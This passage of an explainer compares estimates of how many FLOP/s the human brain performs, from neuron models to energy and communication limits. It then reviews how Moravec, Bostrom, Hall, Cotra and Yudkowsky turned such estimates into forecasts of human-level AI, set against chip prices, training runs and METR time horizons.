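| Fading-memory model without branches | about 100 million | 10^19 |
| Beniaguev's network | 20 billion | 2 × 10^21 |
| The detailed simulation it imitated | about 10^13 (very rough) | 10^24 |

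The new models reduce the whole-brain figure by a factor of 200 to 1,000, so most of the original 2 × 10^21 came from imitating the cell inefficiently. But the result is still above Carlsmith's range, and Spieler's group confirmed that very simple models miss some of what the cell does. On a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a standard model that adds up its inputs and leaks charge got 0.91, while theirs got over 0.99. Their model also became less accurate when they removed most of its internal quantities or simplified how it combines inputs.

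Multiplying by 10^11 neurons also overstates the computation required, since the cerebellum's many granule cells are unlikely to need a model built for a large pyramidal cell. Applying the less compute-intensive of the two new models to the cortex's 16 billion neurons alone gives about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, only three times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Other groups have also simplified detailed simulations without losing much accuracy. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a model that treats a pyramidal cell as a single compartment and uses a small neural network in place of its dendrites. It closely matched the voltage of the full simulation and ran up to ten times as fast. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review, cites a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them simulated in detail. When the model's developers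 replaced these with simple neurons without dendrites, the results were consistent with the original.

All these comparisons share a weakness because their target is itself a simulation. Nobody can yet record every input to a neuron in a living brain, so it is unknown how closely the detailed simulations match real cells. It is also unclear how precisely neurons must fire for a brain to work. If only the average firing rate matters, a program that predicts every spike to the millisecond may be doing far more than necessary.

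Even if a network can predict a neuron's behaviour, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can. Carlsmith compares this with a supercomputer that forecasts a hurricane, since the hurricane can't do the supercomputer's other jobs. Beniaguev's group proposed testing this directly by teaching one real neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

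### Limits from energy and communication

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Sandberg's published limit, which Carlsmith cites, is about 2 × 10^22, because Sandberg used a minimum energy less than half as large.

This is an upper limit, and the brain probably works far below it. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy. If that held for the brain's whole energy budget, it would process roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second. This range overlaps with the mechanistic one, but the overlap is only suggestive because bits aren't FLOP. The limit isn't strict either, since Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for operations that erase nothing. Carlsmith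 still thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this method allows.

The communication method measures how fast signals move. Computer engineers test this with a benchmark that counts traversed edges per second, or TEPS, where an edge is a link between two points in a network. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain has a speed of 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer on the benchmark at the time, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13.

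AI Impacts then converted this to FLOP/s. Among eight supercomputers, the typical machine had about 530 FLOP/s for every edge it could traverse per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

This estimate starts from the same product of synapses and firing rates as the mechanistic estimates, so it isn't independent support for the upper part of their range. Most of the difference comes from allowing 530 FLOP per spike instead of 1 or 100. The 530 comes from the ratio of arithmetic to communication that engineers chose for their machines, and there is no particular reason for a brain to have the same ratio. AI Impacts says it hasn't investigated how similar the two ratios are.

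### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most recent figures are based on older ones. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, multiplies the same number by 10 to 100 to account for the brain's efficiency, which gives 10^24 FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of 100. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a convenient unit and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. Because these papers rely on earlier estimates, their agreement adds little evidence.

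*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) calculates a new estimate of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It allows 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each time a neuron fires and assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire at their physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same formula would give only about 9 × 10^12 to 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The brain doesn't have the energy to run all its neurons at their maximum rate, though that rate might make sense for estimating the peak capacity of a single neuron.

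Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware needed for brain emulation "radically uncertain". They worked out two examples, neither of which can form new long-term memories. One uses very simple spiking neurons, while the other divides each neuron into five compartments, runs the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. They concluded that a human-scale version would need a very large computing cluster but would be within the range of the most powerful ones, such as xAI's Colossus, which at 100,000 chips had a theoretical peak of over 10^20 FLOP/s. They also found that computer memory and the links between chips now limit emulation more than arithmetic does.

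### Which disagreements could experiments settle?

Better measurements of firing rates and synapse counts would narrow the estimates that depend on them, but estimates would still differ because people want different things from the computer. Zanichelli's group define an emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. Drexler's estimate doesn't require reproducing those causes. Zanichelli's group contrast an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. A faithful emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

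Even a simple definition of the brain's FLOP/s can leave open what to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* mentions counting one FLOP every time a neuron, or a connection between neurons, could fire. If each could fire 1,000 times a second, counting neurons gives about 10^14 FLOP/s, and counting connections gives 10^17 to 10^18. Measuring the brain more carefully could not settle which of these to use.

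Researchers begin with different assumptions about how much biological detail matters to the brain's performance. Carlsmith found that some experts start with a simple model that has worked and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Because there is so little evidence either way, the two groups can read the same experiments and reach very different estimates.

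With a complete working model of a small animal's nervous system, researchers could learn which details matter by removing them one at a time and seeing when the behaviour went wrong. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues say that by 2025 models could reproduce some specific behaviours. They recommend collecting detailed data on wiring, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies, to find out which details an emulation needs before anyone attempts a mammal.

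## What have forecasters concluded from these estimates?

Moravec and Kurzweil both used the classic method of turning a brain estimate into a forecast. They plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought over the years, then extended the trend to the year when it would reach the estimate for the brain. Several of these forecasts were roughly right about the hardware, but human-level AI needs more than hardware. Later forecasters asked how much computing it would take to train the program, and recent ones look more at what AI systems can already do.

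### Turning a brain estimate into a date

If the computing a dollar buys doubles at a steady rate, then

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain estimate / computing the budget buys now)

At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought AI chips with a combined speed of about 88 TFLOP/s. Reaching 1 PFLOP/s takes an 11-fold increase, or 3.5 doublings. At two years per doubling, $1,000 would buy 1 PFLOP/s in about seven years, near the end of 2032.

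The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so a tenfold error in the estimate shifts the date by only several years. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings at two years each, so an estimate that is ten times too low makes the predicted date about 6.6 years too early. That is tolerable for a forecast several decades ahead, but brain estimates can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers about 27 years of progress at this rate, and the estimates AI Impacts collected, from 10^12 to 10^28, cover more than a century.

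The doubling time is uncertain too. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A forecaster who used only one of those periods would get a very different date.

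### The dates

In 2004, Moravec recalled how his forecasts had changed. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million Intel processors to reach his first brain estimate of 10^12 operations a second, within about ten years and for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected anyone to pay for such a machine. He predicted instead that a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 operations a second by about 2020 or 2030.

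In 1998 Moravec expected home computers to reach his final estimate, 10^14 instructions a second, before 2030. He had raised his brain estimate tenfold and cut the budget to $1,000, but his forecast date hardly changed because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. He chose $1,000 because a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person. The most powerful supercomputers would reach that speed much sooner, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to create one artificial human.

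*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) based its dates on the fastest supercomputers instead. The fastest machine in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Assuming that speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's estimate of 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and his own estimate of 10^17, for simulating every neuron, between 2015 and 2024. He added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

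J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who wrote the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, defined three levels of human-equivalent computing power and named each after a proponent. In a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute, he set the Kurzweil level at 10^16 operations a second, the Moravec level at 10^13.5 (about 3 × 10^13) and the Minsky level at 10^11. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky maintained that existing computers were powerful enough, and a top personal computer in 2007 could do about 10^11 operations a second.

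Hall assumed that the computing power available at a given price would grow 300-fold every decade. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase over the top personal computer of 2007 would take 20 years, so he expected cheap machines at the Kurzweil level in the late 2020s. He notes that Kurzweil consistently predicted truly human-level machines for 2029. Hall's own best guess was the Moravec level, and he expected a machine at that level to cost $1,000 around 2020.

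Two years after the book came out, Hall wrote that graphics chips had overtaken his forecast. About $500 then bought a couple of TFLOP/s, so a machine at the Moravec level would have needed about $8,000 worth of chips, which he thought a hobbyist could afford.

### What the hardware costs now

Epoch AI rates a chip by multiplying its peak number of operations per second by the number of bits in each value it processes. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought an average of 1.4 × 10^12 of these bit-operations per second. For the 16-bit numbers common in AI, that works out to about $11 per TFLOP/s, or $11,000 per PFLOP/s. These prices cover only the chips and the cards or modules they come on. A working computer costs more and rarely reaches its peak speed.

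| Forecast | Computing power | Predicted date | Chips at end-2025 prices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | $110 | Met by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Home computers before 2030 | $1,100 | Roughly met |
| Bostrom, lower figure | 10^14 | Best supercomputer, 2004 to 2008 | $1,100 | Met by 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10^17 | Best supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | $1.1 million | Met by 2017 |
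| Hall, Moravec level | 3 × 10^13 | $1,000 around 2020 | $360 | Met by 2025 at the latest |
| Hall, Kurzweil level | 10^16 | Cheap by the late 2020s | $110,000 | Not yet |

Bostrom's predicted dates for supercomputers held up well. He reported in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second. By 2017, China's Sunway TaihuLight was running at about 10^17.

Whether Moravec's 1998 forecast has come true depends on what counts as a home computer. One graphics card in a home computer can now match his estimate, but not yet for $1,000. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists a card with 21,760 processing cores running at up to 2.41 GHz. If each core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, the card does about 105 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, just over Moravec's figure. A memory shortage has pushed up prices, and in 2026 The Next Web found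 one version of the card listed at $4,982, nearly two and a half times what Nvidia originally charged for its own version.

Advertised speeds can be misleading. NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) raised the price of the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, from $3,999 to $4,699. The company claims 1 PFLOP/s for it, but Notebookcheck points out that this is for 4-bit numbers and "sparse" arithmetic, which skips some of the zeros. If skipping zeros doubles the speed, the equivalent in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is about 125 TFLOP/s. Anyone who took the advertised figure at face value would wrongly conclude that the price of Drexler's 1 PFLOP/s machine had fallen from $150,000 to under $5,000.

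Hall's forecast for the Kurzweil level is the one most likely to prove too early. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, chips that do 10^16 FLOP/s won't cost $1,000 until about 2037.

Moravec was wrong about who would pay for AI hardware. He expected researchers to wait for cheap machines, but buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last three months of 2025, according to Epoch AI. With budgets like that, a developer can have far more computing power than any of these estimates for the brain long before a home computer does.

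### Does faster hardware bring the software?

The main objection to the classic forecast is that a fast computer can't match human intelligence without the right program. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took this view in the 1970s. He believed that computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins to develop.

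Moravec replied that the pace of AI progress had depended on computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers grew 100,000-fold, but AI programs continued to run on about 1 MIPS. Funding fell, and researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, transcribe speech and drive cars across the country.

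Moravec also had something close to a comparison group in computer chess, which kept improving while the rest of AI stalled. Chess was prestigious enough that companies lent it their largest machines throughout this period. This is good evidence that hardware mattered, but the companies also lent their engineers. Moravec himself credits a handful of good ideas along with a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that programs could examine.

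Hall thought the shortage of computing power had done more lasting damage. It had led researchers to favour methods that ran quickly on the computers they had, and they spent years optimising programs that weren't intelligent. On this view, faster hardware helps partly by letting people try methods that used to be too slow.

What happened after 2005 is harder to reconcile with Moravec's reply. Supercomputers had passed his brain estimate, but Bostrom reported no major breakthrough in general AI in 2005 or 2008. Moravec could fairly answer that AI researchers didn't have those machines. By 2020, however, a $10,000 V100 could do 10^14 FLOP/s, which was his estimate for the brain. Almost any laboratory could afford one, but human-level AI still didn't follow. Either 10^14 is too low or the software was the obstacle. The classic forecast doesn't settle which, because it was only that the hardware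 would be enough for the right program.

Bostrom forecast software separately from hardware. He made what he called a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them, but they didn't. In 2008 he gave a less than 50% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, would exist by 2033.

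Based on his comparison, Drexler instead expects a hardware overhang, in which more than enough computing power is already available whenever the software arrives. He avoids the main objection because he doesn't predict a date.

His argument assumes that the first human-level program will be reasonably efficient. The first version might need a hundred times the computing of a good later one, as early programs often do, and then it could run slowly or cost too much to use widely. But that delay might be short. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance on AI tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall takes two to three years. Cheaper chips alone, improving at 49% a year, would take more than eleven years to produce the same fall. The rest presumably comes from better software and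 competition between sellers.

### From running a model to training one

Machine learning makes the software objection more specific, because a developer needs enough hardware to train the system as well as run it. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which trained on about five million games. But training also uses computing and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so a forecast that includes the computing needed for training covers at least part of the difficulty of creating the software.

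Moravec had anticipated some of this, imagining that factories would train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the results. He estimated 10^14 operations a second for the robot, so the factory computer would do 10^17 a second, or about 3 × 10^24 in a year.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, centred her forecast on training. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* models when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020, then projected how fast better methods would reduce that amount, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend.

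She based the training requirement on several "biological anchors". One is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a billion seconds, or about 32 years, comes to 10^24 FLOP. Another is the computing done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at roughly 10^41 FLOP. Between these extremes, she considered neural networks that take about as much computing to run as the brain, and estimated how much training they would need from the way existing networks improve with more data. Epoch AI says she divided 90% of her confidence among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

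*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises Cotra's result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Errors in the brain estimate can matter even more in this kind of forecast. If a network ten times as large also needs ten times as much data, training it takes 100 times as much computing. If the price of computing halves every two years and nothing else changes, a tenfold error in the brain estimate then changes the date by about 13 years instead of 6.6.

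### Yudkowsky's criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He accepts that human-level AI will come eventually, since brains show that the problem has a solution, but he denies that anyone can work out the date from the brain's computing power. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, the first with Moravec in 1988. The fictional Moravec predicts human-level AI around 2010, earlier than the date the real Moravec later recalled for a $10,000 machine.

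His main reason is that a brain and an AI program use computing in very different ways, so he thinks matching the brain on one quantity proves little. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The comparison is a little unfair to Moravec, because computing power limits what a program can do much more directly than electrical power does. But it identifies a gap in his argument, since even a perfect measurement of the brain wouldn't show how much computing the first successful program will need.

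Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make Cotra's numbers obsolete. A character who speaks for Open Philanthropy suggests that her forecast might still serve as a soft upper limit, because a better method could only move the date earlier. If so, 2052 is too late to be anyone's best guess. Yudkowsky did think 2052 was too late, and he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

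Yudkowsky looks closer to right about the date so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, judges that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". But it credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would keep improving as developers trained larger models, and finds that most of her disputed assumptions held up better than her critics' alternatives. So a forecaster can learn something useful from the brain about how much computing AI needs and still get the date badly wrong.

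### Brain estimates beside recent training runs

The next table compares training runs with the computing a brain does in a billion seconds.

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Brain for a billion seconds, at the speech estimate of 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| Training GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 × 10^23 |
| Brain for a billion seconds, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 4 × 10^25 |
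| Brain for a billion seconds, at 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 |
| 100,000 chips for 100 days, at a third of their peak speed | 3 × 10^26 |

The last row is a calculation for a cluster like the first version of xAI's Colossus, with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their newest models, so the clusters they own are a better guide than their announcements.

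A cluster of this size can do more computing in 100 days than a brain does in 32 years, even at the top of Carlsmith's range. If a program could learn as efficiently as a person, developers would already have enough hardware to train it. How much less efficiently programs learn is now a more important unknown than the brain's speed, and researchers can't estimate it by counting neurons or measuring speech regions.

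### What forecasters use now

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most current forecasts for human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. People who give later dates tend to expect today's methods to reach a dead end.

Many recent forecasts start from "time horizons", a term that Cotra's report helped to popularise. Forecasters now define a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

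These forecasts work much like Moravec's. A forecaster extends a trend until it reaches a threshold, such as a task that takes a person a month, and reads off the date. The trend is so steep that a threshold ten times too low makes the date only about ten months too early. The trend also measures what programs can do, so it includes progress in software as well as hardware.

The threshold is still a matter of judgement, because completing long tasks in a test isn't the same as doing a person's job. The trend is also getting harder to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so a forecast that depends on month-long tasks has to extend the trend well past the reliable data.
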